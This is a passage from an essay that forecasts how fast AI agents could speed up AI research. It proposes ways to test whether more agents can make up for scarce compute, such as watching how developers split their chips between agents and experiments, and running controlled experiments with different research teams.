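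Some observers expect the acceleration to compound before any of these limits matter. In Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Chip supply will probably grow quickly until about 2030, so such an acceleration could finish while compute is still plentiful. But few people predicted the pace of the past year. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Forecasts for 2027 should therefore have wide margins of error in both directions.

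### Telling the two views apart

The best test would be a developer whose research compute grows slowly while its AI labour keeps growing fast. If labour can replace compute, the time horizon would keep doubling about every seven months and be 11 times as long after two years. Otherwise, under the proportional-growth model, it would be only about three times as long, even allowing for the delay before algorithmic progress slows. METR's measurements are probably good enough to distinguish these outcomes, if METR has enough long tasks by then.

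How developers split their chips between running AI agents and running experiments could provide earlier evidence. If more agents can make up for fewer experiments, a developer short of chips would move some from experiments to agents. If research needs both in fixed proportion, extra agents would produce more ideas than the developer could test, so it would keep chips for experiments even if running more agents took few chips. Developers do not currently publish this split.

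An experiment would be faster still. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needs experiments more than further theory. A developer could double the number of AI agents on some teams, double the compute for tests on others, and compare the algorithms they find with those of teams that got neither. If doubling the agents helped almost as much when compute was scarce as when it was plentiful, slow compute growth would be much less of an obstacle to progress. The teams would need to work on models of several sizes, because agents may be able to do without large experiments only if the methods they are looking for also work in small ones.
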